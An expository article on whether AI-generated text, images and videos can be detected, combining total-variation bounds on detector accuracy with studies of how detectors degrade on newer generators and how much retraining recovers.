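GANs dominated image generation for several years, but most image generators now use diffusion. Developers add noise to real images and train a network to remove it, and the trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image. Chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Neither method needs a discriminator, although some developers still use one for some tasks, such as making a diffusion model faster.

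GAN training does not leave behind a useful detector either. Developers normally discard the discriminator because its only purpose is to train the generator, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (2023) explains. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than guess. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021), a study of networks that outline objects in images, warns that a discriminator may even lose its ability to recognize fakes once the generated outlines become realistic. In *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (2021), Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues found that discriminators did poorly on videos from unknown sources, even when several were used together.

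Separate detectors can do better, but they also have trouble with unfamiliar methods. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), a detector trained on one GAN's images also recognised those from other GANs, but its accuracy dropped to nearly 50% on some diffusion models because it classified most of their images as real.

Most companies that build generators do not train them against any public detector, so the vanishing gradients and circling seen in GANs are a poor guide to how their products will change. GANs are a better comparison when someone trains a model against a detector. A forger can do this with a downloadable detector, and an AI developer does it by rewarding a language model for satisfying a monitor.

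## Is there a point at which no detector can work?

According to the theory behind GANs, no detector could do better than chance against a generator that reproduced the distribution of real data exactly. But some errors become unavoidable well before that point. Whenever a person and a generator could both have produced an item, even an ideal detector will sometimes be wrong, and how often depends on how much human and generated output overlap.

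Suppose that a detector sees only how an essay begins:

| Opening | Essays by people | Essays by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | 40% | 10% |
| Question | 30% | 20% |
| Statistic | 20% | 30% |
| Definition | 10% | 40% |

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. Here that event is an essay beginning with a statistic or a definition, which has a probability of 70% for the chatbot and 30% for people, so TV is 0.4. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that can't produce any of the same items.

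Getting a flag is also an event, so a detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes flagged and the share of genuine items passed, has the limit

(TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2,

which is 70% in this example. The best detector reaches the limit by flagging everything that is more likely to come from the generator, as the optimal discriminator in a GAN does. Schnell points out that perfect accuracy requires a TV of 1, so every text that the chatbot might write would have to be one that no person could write.

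The limit depends on what the detector sees. If it read the whole essay, TV could be larger than 0.4 but not smaller.

### A ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUROC. At any threshold, the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging this maximum over all false positive rates gives

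AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Best balanced accuracy | Ceiling on AUROC | Most fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 59.5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99.5% | 91% |

The last column is the most relevant to schools. A detector can catch 90% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate only if the TV is at least 0.89.

Even an ideal detector usually falls short of the AUROC ceiling. It can reach the ceiling only if every item is either impossible for one of the sources or equally likely from both. In the essay example, the formula allows an AUROC of 82%, but the best possible detector reaches 75%.

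### More samples from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one item to examine. A social media account may have posted 1,000 messages, and if they all come from the same source, small differences between human and AI text add up.

Their proof works by counting. If TV is 0.1 for a single message, there is some feature that is 10 percentage points more common in generated messages than in human ones. Suppose that 50% of human messages have it and 60% of generated ones do. The detector flags an account if more than 55% of its messages have the feature. With n independent messages, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−n·TV²/2) for either kind of account, so

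TV(n samples) ≥ 1 − 2exp(−n·TV²/2).

For 1,000 messages, this gives a TV of at least 0.986, so the best balanced accuracy is at least 99.3%, compared with 55% for one message. But the number of messages needed grows quickly as the generator's output gets closer to human writing. If the TV for one message were 0.01, the same guarantee would take 100,000 messages.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. The AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source together rather than one alone. The gain is suspiciously large, since averaging two independent scores would normally raise 73% to only about 81%. Something else may have contributed, such as the same texts appearing in both training and test pairs.

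Samples that depend on each other give a detector less information than independent ones. A thousand copies of one message are no more informative than a single copy, and the sentences of an essay, which share a topic and an author, fall between identical copies and independent samples. In the version of the theorem for dependent samples, detection requires more samples as the dependence gets stronger and the groups of related samples get larger. Longer texts still help in practice, and in the same experiments the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as they got more text.

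The samples must also come from one source, a condition that isn't met if somebody writes half of their posts and generates the rest. People also differ in how often they use a given feature. In the counting example, a person who uses the feature in 60% of their own messages is almost certain to be falsely accused once the detector has 1,000 of them. More samples make this mistake more likely unless the detector accounts for how that person normally writes.

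*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that 12 *New York Times* writers differed more in grammar from each other than from language models.

### One essay from an unknown writer

A teacher may have only one essay and no reliable sample of the student's earlier writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out the consequences. Suppose that for a share π of students, the TV between their own writing and a chatbot's is at most δ. A detector that catches a share β of chatbot essays must wrongly flag each of these students at a rate of at least β − δ. Its average false positive rate over all students is therefore at least

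π × (β − δ).

With π = 10%, δ = 0.05 and β = 80%, that is 7.5%, or 750 false accusations if 10,000 honest students each submit one essay. A university could instead cap the false positive rate at 1% for every student. If one student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the chatbot's, the detector can catch at most 6% of chatbot essays.

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured π or δ. Garland finds them plausible partly because early detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native speakers in Liang's experiment. But a bad detector can fail where a better one would succeed. Garland also explains that a classifier's balanced accuracy, *a*, gives only a lower bound on TV, 2*a* − 1, so low accuracy does not prove that TV is small.

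Schnell describes a study with contrary results. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. They reported that the detectors could distinguish these essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and they found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers.

Garland's formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a detector's error rates how many students could write almost exactly like a chatbot. If a detector catches 95% of chatbot essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones, at most 0.6% of students can be within 0.05 of the chatbot. Commercial detectors rarely flagged admissions essays from before ChatGPT. If they also catch most chatbot-written admissions essays, very few applicants can write almost exactly like a chatbot.

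### Do better generators come closer to human output?

Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder as language models advance. Their formula implies this only if better models have a smaller TV from human text, which they state as an assumption and support with two small tests. In one, simple networks learned artificial sequences of three symbols. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after sorting its whole vocabulary into five groups. In both tests, larger models came closer to the original text.

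*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection a "transient phenomenon", on the grounds that convergence with human text is the goal of training. This is a fair description of the first stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of mostly human text. Even then, getting close over a whole essay is hard. The paper cites Pinsker's inequality,

TV ≤ √(KL/2),

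where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. The losses add up from word to word. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less on a 500-word essay, the average loss per word can be at most 0.00004.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful. This post-training rewards answers that people like, which need not resemble what people write. For example, if 20% of human essays contain a spelling mistake and a chatbot's essays never do, the chatbot spells better than people, but the total variation distance (TV) between human and chatbot essays is at least 0.2.

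The best test of this is by Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave the opening of a human text to a base model, which has only had pretraining, and to the post-trained version of the same model. They then compared continuations of similar length in five genres, including news and college essays:

| Detector | Base model's text flagged | Post-trained model's text flagged |
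|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

These detectors may miss base models partly because their developers trained them mostly on chatbot output, so the low detection rates don't prove that base models write like people. But a comparison that used no detector also suggests that base models write more like people than post-trained models do. In all five genres, the base models' text shared more and longer word sequences with a large collection of text from before 2023 than the post-trained models' text did, and the human originals shared the most.

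Several other studies point the same way:

- *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) trained a model with human feedback, a common form of post-training. Its answers got better, but also longer, more repetitive and easier to detect.
- Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared the vocabulary of four ChatGPT models with that of 240 people. The two newer models, o4 mini and 4.5, were less like people than 3.5 and 4.
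- Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for news stories. Newer post-trained models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than older base models, which already used a narrower range than journalists. (This comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of post-training.)

Newer models also appear to be harder to detect. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), language models judged whether texts were human or generated. Their average accuracy was 80% on texts from Llama 3.3 70B but 72.8% on those from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. However, the judges differed widely. Across all the generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 99.2% of the time and Qwen2-72B 48.5%. If half of the texts were human, Gemini's result means that TV was at least 0.98 on this material, so the weaker judges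 failed for some reason other than overlap.

Better language models also make better detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested 72 models released over two years and found that newer models were better at recognising AI authorship, with no sign of a plateau.

Better generators have not automatically produced text closer to human writing, although they could. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, argues that nothing prevents AI output from getting arbitrarily close to natural content. A forger can use a base model or train a model to imitate one person's writing, while most chatbot companies have little reason to do either. A company can also add a watermark to keep its output easy to distinguish from human writing.

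### When every pixel counts as a sample

For images, Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, treat pixels much as Chakraborty and colleagues later treated messages. Let d be the smallest TV from real images that a GAN's design allows, and n the number of pixels. An ideal detector's chance of error is then at most

(1 − d²)^(n/2).

If d is 0.01, this is 61% for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which is no guarantee because guessing is wrong only half the time. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, it is practically zero. A forger would therefore need an extremely accurate generator to fake a high-resolution image.

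The formula's weak point is its assumption that pixels are independent samples from one distribution. If they were, a photograph would be no more likely than the same pixels in random order, and d would measure only whether the generator gets the mix of colours right. Agarwal and Varshney assume this to simplify the problem. They extend the result to images made of separate patches, but still treat the pixels inside each patch as independent. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are usually similar, so a million of them provide much less information than a million independent samples. The numbers are therefore much too optimistic about detection, though a large image does generally give a detector more evidence than a small copy of it.

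Arjovsky and Bottou's argument about thin sheets holds even if pixels are not independent. If real and generated images hardly ever coincide, the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is close to 1 and a nearly perfect detector exists, however good the fakes look to people.

### Why real detectors fail sooner

An ideal detector uses the exact probability that each source would produce an item, but a real one has to learn from examples, and none of them come from generators released after its training. In Pathak and Dufour's experiment with face generators, detectors from the previous round missed nearly all of the newest fakes. Yet the newest detectors caught 86% of them with a false positive rate of at most 5%, so the TV between real and fake faces was at least 0.81. The fakes still differed substantially from real faces, but the older detectors had learned to look for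 the wrong features.

Detection accuracy may drop to 50% on a new generator because the new fakes overlap with genuine material, or only because the detector wasn't trained on fakes like them. Researchers can test this by training a new detector on the new generator's output. If that detector works, the old one was out of date. If it also fails, the overlap may be real, but a better design or more training data might still work, so repeated failures can't prove that detection is impossible.

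A general-purpose detector has a harder task than any of these formulas describe, because it has to separate many kinds of writers or photographs from many generators at once. It may do very well on most combinations and still be unable to tell one generator's text from the writing of a particular group of people.

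## What happens to image and video detectors that are not updated?

Many image and video detectors are never retrained after release. They can fail even before generators improve, because the fakes they are used on differ from those in their training data.

Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar videos even before they have had much time to go out of date, as the Deepfake Detection Challenge showed in 2020. Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others ran the contest. According to *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021), 2,265 teams took part and the best system had an accuracy of 82.56% on a public test set. The organisers also tested the entries on videos assembled for the same contest that the teams never saw, which *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes as a much better measure of the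 state of the art. On these hidden videos, the best entry got only about 65% right, according to Facebook's announcement of the results.

Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. If a detector was nearly perfect before, a fall of that size means that it is now more or less guessing. Commercial detectors did better, and so did detectors that the researchers had fine-tuned on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. (BitMind tested its video model on this same benchmark.)

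Fakes from the web differ from those in older benchmarks in many ways. They may come from newer generators, but they have also been compressed several times and may have captions on top. To isolate the effect of a detector's age, researchers need fakes from different years collected in the same way.

### Three years of images on X

Users of the social network X can write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built CONVEX, a dataset of over 150,000 pairs of notes and posts. They took from it all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had classified as AI-generated. For comparison, they drew an equal number of genuine photographs posted with misleading captions, matched by year.

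They ran six detectors on these images without retraining any of them. SPAI, RINE and BFree are specialised image detectors. Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini are general-purpose models that accept images, and the researchers asked them to answer "AI" or "real". All six caught fewer fakes as time went on. These are the four for which Chrysidis and colleagues give exact figures:

| Detector | Fakes caught, early 2023 | Fakes caught, late 2025 | Genuine images wrongly flagged, all years |
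|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False positive rates stayed roughly the same throughout, so the detectors had become worse at telling fakes from genuine photographs. If the scores of both had dropped, for example because X changed how it processes images, the false positive rate would have fallen along with the detection rate, and lowering the threshold might have corrected the problem.

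By late 2025, the detector RINE flagged fakes only slightly more often than genuine photographs. On a platform where 1% of images are fake, about 1.3% of the images it flagged would be fake, barely better than picking images at random. It was not much use in early 2023 either, when the figure would have been 2.4%.

BFree, a detector released in 2025, did much better on images from early 2023 than on images from 2025. How current a detector is depends on its training data, so a new one can already be out of date when it is released.

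The study has some weaknesses:

- It includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Those that fooled everyone are missing, so the true detection rates may be lower still. The selection may also have changed over time. If note writers have become better at spotting realistic fakes, perhaps with the help of chatbots, the 2025 images would be harder for that reason alone.
- The genuine images are all photographs that somebody used misleadingly. Many such pictures are old or heavily compressed, so the false positive rates may not apply to ordinary holiday snaps.
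- Gemma 3 helped to label the images, although it could read the notes when it did so. This may have flattered its results in the test.
- The general-purpose models may have seen some of the 2023 images in training, which would exaggerate their decline.

Labelling errors are a smaller worry. When Chrysidis and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels on images. If the other 9% were genuine photographs, RINE's true detection rate would have fallen from about 79% to 40%, a steeper drop than the one measured. Changes in what people notice could explain part of the decline, but probably not most of it, since RINE and BFree lost nearly half of their detection rate.

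### Videos of people speaking

When a detector fails on videos from the web, it is hard to tell whether the cause was a new generator, compression or unusual content. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a more controlled test, with 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and 2,420 matching generated clips.

Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each real clip, and seven video generators from 2025 and 2026 made new clips from the descriptions. Three of the generators also made versions that started from the real clip's first frame. All clips last five seconds, have the same resolution and file format, and contain no sound or large captions.

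Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 76% to 94% on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces, and from 44% to 70% on DF26. DFD-FCG, the best detector on Celeb-DF++, fell from 94.3% there to 49.8% on DF26. GenD-PE was the best on DF26, with 69.7%.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of real videos and versions of them in which software has altered the face. In DF26, the generators made the whole scene, so there is no join between a fake face and a real background. The test therefore measures how well detectors trained on one type of fake detect another. It doesn't compare up-to-date generators with up-to-date detectors, so we can't conclude from these poor results that generators have outpaced detectors.

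The Celeb-DF++ results also show that old training data are not always a handicap. Detectors trained only on 2019 fakes did well on a collection released six years later, because it too consisted of manipulated faces. A detector that is not updated may work for years and then fail within months when forgers switch techniques.

People had trouble with DF26 as well. In 232 sessions, volunteers, most of them students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the generated clips as fake, compared with 74.5% of the fakes from Celeb-DF++. They called only 24% of the real DF26 clips fake, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, and Shykula and colleagues are too harsh in describing the 52.6% as barely above chance. The volunteers also had to judge short, silent clips without knowing where the video came from.

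### Older detectors and a crowd of people

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors from 2018 to 2023 on animated and swapped faces from newer generators. The best detector, UCF, had an average AUROC of 72.5%. Human viewers reached 93.1%.

The human AUROC reflects the combined ratings of many viewers, not the performance of a typical one. Each of the 271 participants rated 20 clips from a pool of 320, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each clip, about 17 on average, before calculating the AUROC. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, but the combined ratings still identified only 47.5% of the fakes from four especially advanced generators.

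The comparison is also small, with 40 fake clips for each generator or group, half of them low-resolution copies. Its newest detector dates from 2023, so the comparison adds evidence about static detectors but not about the best detectors available in 2026.

Knowing the broad type of a generator is not enough to predict whether an old detector will work on it. Hasan and colleagues argue that diffusion models are harder to detect than GANs because they leave fewer telltale traces and because many detectors have learned patterns specific to GANs. But in their own test, the ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 49% on AniFaceDiff and 76% on FADM, though both use diffusion. FADM was the easiest to detect of all the generators tested.

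### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot to check a picture. Community Notes on X often link to an answer from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence that an image is synthetic.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how well chatbots detect fake election material between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers used AI tools to make the fakes, such as a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and then asked chatbots whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says some chatbots attributed the fakes to real photographers or made up stories about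 the events.

Gemini was a partial exception. A California law that took effect on August 2 requires companies to label the images their tools generate, and when Gemini was tested after that date, it read the labels in the image files and did better. But reading labels is a different skill from recognising a fake by its appearance, and it doesn't work if the file has no label that the chatbot can read. In a follow-up test two months later, chatbots still failed to spot generated images because most of them don't look for the labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

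In *AI Fools Itself*, the news-rating company NewsGuard asked three leading chatbots about videos from OpenAI's generator Sora (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of the prompts. One of the three was ChatGPT, which OpenAI also develops, so sharing a developer with the generator did not solve the problem.

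General-purpose models did much better than this on the images from X. Part of the reason may be that Chrysidis and colleagues made them choose between "AI" and "real", while a chatbot that gets an open question can describe the scene as if it were genuine. The fakes in the chatbot tests were also newer on average, and NewsGuard used videos. Companies update their chatbots often, but the updates won't help much here unless they include training for this task.

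### Why learned traces fail to transfer

A detector learns whatever best separates the fakes in its training data from the genuine items. This may be a trace of one generator rather than something fakes have in common. The detector can then misclassify items even if it has also learned a more lasting clue.

Suppose that 95% of the fakes in a training set have a faint grid pattern, left by the generator, while 1% of genuine photographs happen to have something similar. Wrong shadows appear in 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine photographs. If the detector treats the two clues as independent and starts from even odds, it will reason as follows about a picture that has wrong shadows but no grid:

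- The wrong shadows make it 12 times as likely to be fake (60% divided by 5%).
- The missing grid makes it about 20 times less likely to be fake (5% divided by 99%).
- The odds are therefore about 0.6 to 1, which is a probability of 38%, and the detector lets the picture through.

Now suppose a new generator leaves no grid but still gets the shadows wrong in 60% of its images. The old detector misses all of these fakes because, although it learned about shadows, it also learned that pictures without the grid are nearly always genuine. A detector that looked only at shadows would have caught 60% of the fakes from each generator, but would also have raised more false alarms.

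The old detector's false positive rate stays at 1% because genuine photographs have not changed. This matches the results from X, where detectors missed more and more fakes without raising more false alarms. It also fits the earlier finding that a detector trained on one GAN's images classified most images from some diffusion models as real.

The trace may also come from how the dataset was put together. If the genuine clips come from a video site, which compresses everything, and the fakes come straight from the generator, a detector can get a perfect score in training by treating compressed clips as genuine. It fails once a forger uploads a fake to the same site, because the site compresses the fake too. Shykula and colleagues converted all their clips to one format partly to remove such shortcuts, and rejected clips with on-screen text for the same reason.

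Video resolution can also affect a detector's performance. When Hasan and colleagues compared high- and low-resolution versions of their videos, one detector, Xception, gained more than eight percentage points of AUROC from the higher resolution, while two others did worse. The average gain was about two points.

Some detectors did far worse than chance on DF26. One called Effort had an AUROC of 13.6% on clips from Grok Imagine, so it usually rated real clips as more suspicious than fakes. Reversing its scores would have given 86.4%, which means it was detecting a real difference between the two groups but scoring it in the wrong direction. Perhaps the generated clips were cleaner than real footage, and Effort had learned to treat small blemishes as signs of tampering. Reversing the scores would not work in general, because Effort did better than chance on some other generators.

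People and detectors also seem to respond to different cues. Volunteers recognised 76.5% of the Grok Imagine clips as fake, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% AUROC on them. The volunteers recognised only 25.2% of the clips that the open-source generator LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame, and they called real clips fake about as often. Three of the detectors had an AUROC of about 80% or more on those LTX clips. Similarly, all three specialised detectors in the CONVEX study missed a fairly clean fake of the pope with a rainbow flag, but the general-purpose models identified it, probably because the scene was implausible. The reverse happened with a picture that appeared to show Joe Biden. Combining the two approaches might therefore catch more fakes, but it would also combine their false alarms.

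### Training on the new fakes

If old training data caused most of the failures on DF26, newer data should help. Shykula and colleagues tested this with GenD-PE, the best of the nine detectors. They trained it again from its general-purpose starting point, this time on podium videos from a single DF26 generator, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. The table shows the AUROC for some of the generators and the average over all ten combinations of generator and method:

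| Training data | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Kling 3.0 | LTX 2.3, from a real frame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (2019) | 66.5% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 50.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 78.5% | 72.3% |

After training on HunyuanVideo clips, the detector performed excellently on clips from Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1, though its training data included none from either. It needed very little material, since DF26 has only 71 real podium clips. It probably did not succeed just by recognising the source of the real clips, because most of those used in training came from a different source than those in the test.

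The result also shows that the old detectors had not reached a theoretical limit. An AUROC of 96.8% is possible only if the total variation distance between the real clips and Grok Imagine's is at least 0.75, according to the formula that links the two measures. A detector could therefore still find clear differences, at least in clips like these.

But the detector improved on some generators and got worse on others. Training on HunyuanVideo didn't improve detection of Kling 3.0 clips, and it lowered the score by almost 20 points on LTX clips, which the version trained on 2019 data had handled well. Training on Wan clips hardly changed the average, and training on LTX clips lowered it, so a developer who had picked LTX would have released an update that was worse than the old version. LTX training also made the detector worse at recognising LTX clips that started from a real frame, perhaps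 because 71 scenes were too few. The experiment used one detector and one small training set per generator, so it can't show why HunyuanVideo was so much more useful than the other two.

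## How much does retraining recover?

Shykula and colleagues retrained their detector on one generator at a time, which made it better at detecting some fakes and worse at detecting others. A company that sells a detector would more likely keep its old training data and add each new generator as it comes out. Researchers can test this approach by training a detector on the generators released up to some date and testing it on the ones that came next. They then add those to the training data, test on the following ones, and so on.

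Each step shows how well the detector does on generators it has never seen and how well it still does on the old ones. A test that ignores release dates can be misleading, because the detector may be trained on a 2024 generator and then tested on a 2021 generator as if it were new.

### Replaying the history of image generators

In an early test of retraining, *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) used 14 generators from June 2020 to March 2023. Once a generator was in the training data, the detector recognised at least 96% of its images, and it continued to do so as more generators were added. After the first five generators, the detector also ranked unfamiliar fakes well, with an AUROC of 98% or more on at least eight of the next nine.

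Training on images from one generator improved detection of images from related generators. Adding Latent Diffusion to the training data improved results on its descendants, including Stable Diffusion, and also on Midjourney, whose design is secret. Images from Adobe's Firefly, the last of the 14 generators, remained hard to detect even after training on all the others.

In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 36 generators released between March 2017 and August 2024. They divided the generators into nine groups of four by release date, and compressed, blurred and resized the test images to resemble pictures on social media. The best of their fairly simple detectors had an average AUROC of 94.2% and an accuracy of 84% on the next group.

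Detection results dropped slightly when the first text-to-image diffusion models came out at the end of 2021, and more sharply with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Detectors therefore worked well on new generators of a familiar type but did worse when the technique changed.

The replay gives detectors an advantage they didn't have at the time, because the best one was built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from 2023 that nobody could have used in 2018. Also, one group spans two months and the last spans 13, so the 94.2% describes how well a detector does on the next four generators, not how well it does after six months.

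### Retraining on newer fakes

The newest generator in AI-GenBench is from August 2024. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, tested detectors on more recent ones. They also retrained the three specialised detectors from the study of images on X, using a recent dataset called XPlainVerse. The table shows the average AUROC on 14 generators that the new training data do not include:

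| Detector | As released | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 63.8% | 87.9% |
| SPAI | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| B-Free | 93.3% | 91.4% |

The same new data helped RINE greatly, made little difference to SPAI and slightly harmed B-Free. One reason may be that 98.4% of the new fakes came from a single generator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. RINE improved most on Nano Banana Pro, another Google generator, where its AUROC rose from 34% to 94%.

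Giakoumoglou and colleagues' own detector, FOX, did better than any of these. They compared it with detectors trained on the same data, including DINO-MAC, which like FOX builds on the newer image model DINOv3:

| Detector | All 33 generators | 21 released after June 2024 | 14 released after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 96.1% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| B-Free | 91.6% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| DINO-MAC | 91.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
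| RINE | 85.6% | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| SPAI | 82.2% | 82.7% | 82.5% |

FOX lost 2.7 points between the first column and the last, while DINO-MAC lost 5.9. The two dates are those of the images used to choose between versions of each detector during training, so these results are not a forecast made in 2024. The training images are newer, since Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from around the second date. Despite its high average, FOX failed almost completely on one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, where its AUROC was 53.6%.

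Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, built a harder test from the output of 42 generators. They wrote each prompt from a description of a real photograph so that detectors could not rely on differences in subject matter. They sorted the images by difficulty, not by release date. For the hardest set, they chose real and generated images with similar content and quality, then applied one to five kinds of processing to each, such as compression, blurring or watermarking. Without training on REALIS, the best specialised detector had an AUROC of 55.0% on this set, and the best general-purpose model, a version of Gemma 4, had 62.2%. The best detector trained on REALIS reached 75.2%, which is much better but still far from reliable.

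Miyachi and Uys provide the most direct evidence on regular updates, though they run the system they tested. Besides the November and April releases of BitMind's image detector, they tested one from January and three releases of the video detector:

| Release | AUROC on images | AUROC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| January 2026 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| April 2026 | 90.2% | 93.6% |

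The share of pairs in which the detector ranked a genuine item as more suspicious than a fake fell from 15.8% to 9.8% for images and from 13.6% to 6.4% for videos. The updates removed more than a third of the ranking errors for images and about half for videos. New data may not explain all of the improvement, because the detectors' design could also change between releases. The later releases had trained on output from the generators in the test, so the table shows only how far they caught up with those generators.

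### Why the scores are lower outside the laboratory

AUROCs above 90% seem to conflict with the results from X, where RINE's detection rate fell from 75% to 39%. Differences in the data explain part of the gap. The detectors tested on X got no updates, while a retrained detector has often been trained on output from close relatives of the generators in the test. Researchers also choose cleaner material. AI-GenBench, for instance, leaves out drawings, cartoons and low-resolution images, all of which people post online.

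Compression also makes detection harder, because a picture that has passed through several websites and messaging apps has usually lost some of the faint traces that detectors rely on. After training on REALIS, RINE had an AUROC of 96.3% on the ordinary test images but 72.2% on processed versions of them.

Training on compressed images improves detection. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) returned to AI-GenBench and changed how they altered the training images. Replacing harsh, artificial distortions with milder ones raised the average AUROC on the next group of generators from 90.1% to 92.3%. Compressing images up to three times instead of once raised it to 93.3%. Their best combination of settings reached 97.4%. But the training images now went through nearly the same processing as the test images, so the gain could be smaller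 on a website that processes images differently.

The remaining difference is the threshold, which AUROC ignores. Many detectors flag everything that scores above 0.5, which can work badly on a new generator:

- In Epstein and colleagues' replay, the detector had a perfect AUROC on the generator GLIDE before training on it, but recognised only 15% of its images.
- FOX had an AUROC of 90.0% on Firefly, but an accuracy of 58.7%.
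- One detector trained on REALIS had an AUROC of about 92% on a version of the generator FLUX.1, but flagged only 35% of its images.
- BitMind's image detector had an AUROC of 99.5% on AI-GenBench and flagged 86% of the fakes. It flagged only 41% of those from LaMa, a tool that fills in part of a photograph.

For example, suppose genuine photographs score below 0.05, familiar fakes score above 0.9 and a new generator's fakes score between 0.1 and 0.4. Every new fake scores higher than every genuine photograph, so the AUROC is 100%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the new fakes.

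A developer can fix this without images from the new generator by setting the threshold from genuine photographs, for example at the score that only 1% of them exceed. In the GLIDE case, that would have caught nearly every fake. It would not have helped the detectors on X, which already flagged roughly 30% of genuine images, because a lower threshold would have flagged even more of them.

### Forgetting old generators

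The cheapest way to update a detector is to train it only on the newest fakes, but it may then get worse at catching older ones. Pellegrini and colleagues measured this by updating a DINOv2 detector in several ways. The first two columns of results are AUROCs, and the cost is the average amount of training data per update:

| Images used for each update | Next four generators | Generators released so far | Cost |
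|---|---|---|---|
| All images so far | 94.6% | 99.3% | 100% |
| New images only | 91.7% | 96.2% | 23% |
| New images and 10,000 old ones | 92.4% | 98.1% | 30% |
| New images and a shrinking share of old ones | 93.4% | 98.7% | 43% |

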